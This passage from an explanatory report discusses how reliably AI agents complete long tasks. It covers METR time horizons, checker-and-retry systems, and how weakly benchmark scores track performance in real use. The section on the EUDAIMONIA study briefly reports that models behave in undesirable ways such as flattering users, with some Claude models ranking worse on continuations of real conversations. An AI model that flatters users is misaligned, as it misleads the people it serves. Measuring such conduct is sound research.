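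If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, extrapolating from the February figures gives Opus 4.6 a 99% reliability horizon of about nine seconds. This more likely reflects a poor fit at the edge of the curve than the model's actual reliability. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, it would succeed half the time overall, and eight times in a row on about 33% of tasks. If it had an even chance on every task, it would succeed eight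 times in a row on only 0.4% of them.

### Systems that check and retry

Growing time horizons are also evidence that agents have become steadier. A job of several hours takes many steps, so an agent that could not recover from its own mistakes would rarely finish one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the time horizon, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This is compatible with the Princeton results, because an agent can recover from more errors, and so finish more jobs, while still taking a different route each time and succeeding on one attempt but failing on another.

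A system can also be more reliable than the model inside it. Suppose a model gets 90% of jobs right, and a checker accepts every correct result and one in five incorrect ones. Whenever the checker rejects a result, the model tries again. If attempts are independent, about 98% of the accepted results are correct (0.90/0.92), and the chance of eight correct results in a row rises from 43% to 84%. The voting system that completed more than a million steps of Tower of Hanoi used the same idea.

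Li and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.7% of the tasks in a single attempt, and at least once in 20 attempts on 89.4%. With a perfect checker, retries could in principle raise the model's actual success rate to 89.4%. But many failed attempts ended normally after valid changes to the records, so a checker that looked only for error messages would have accepted them. A retry can also do harm if the failed attempt has already sent money to the wrong person.

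*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends recording which required checks ran in time, and including failed attempts, recovery and human review in the cost of each success. Weak checks may miss an error even if all of them run.

People can also check a model's output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants, despite their imperfect reliability, because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. When such projects succeed, crediting the model alone would be a mistake, because the result also depends on its software and reviewers. Similarly, a change of harness on ARC-AGI-3 moved one model's score by 36 points or more.

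### Whether benchmark scores predict steadiness in use

The most direct evidence would come from comparing many models' ARC scores with how much accuracy each model loses when users reword requests or add details late. None of the experiments described here made that comparison, but some compared other benchmarks with measures closer to actual use.

In the medical trial, Bean and colleagues picked 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did when using the same models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. The comparison covers ten scenarios but only three models, so it is weak evidence about whether a model with a higher score would serve users better.

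*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) ranks models by how often they behave in undesirable ways, such as flattering the user. Across 15 models, its rankings on opening messages and on continuations of real conversations had a correlation of 0.73. However, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 fell from fifth and sixth on opening messages to 11th and 14th on continuations. The study measures conduct, and results for reasoning may differ.

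Three of the models in Li and colleagues' experiment also have official ARC-AGI-3 scores: 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success on the business tasks ranks them differently, with Opus 5 first and Astra last. Ranking them by steadiness does give the ARC-AGI-3 order, since two attempts at the same task ended differently 7% of the time for Astra, 8% for Opus 5 and 20% for Sol. However, the rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six, and the difference between 7% and 8% is too small to mean anything. Steadiness on an unchanged task is also only part of robustness, because a model that gives the same answer every time may still give a wrong one when a customer phrases the request differently.
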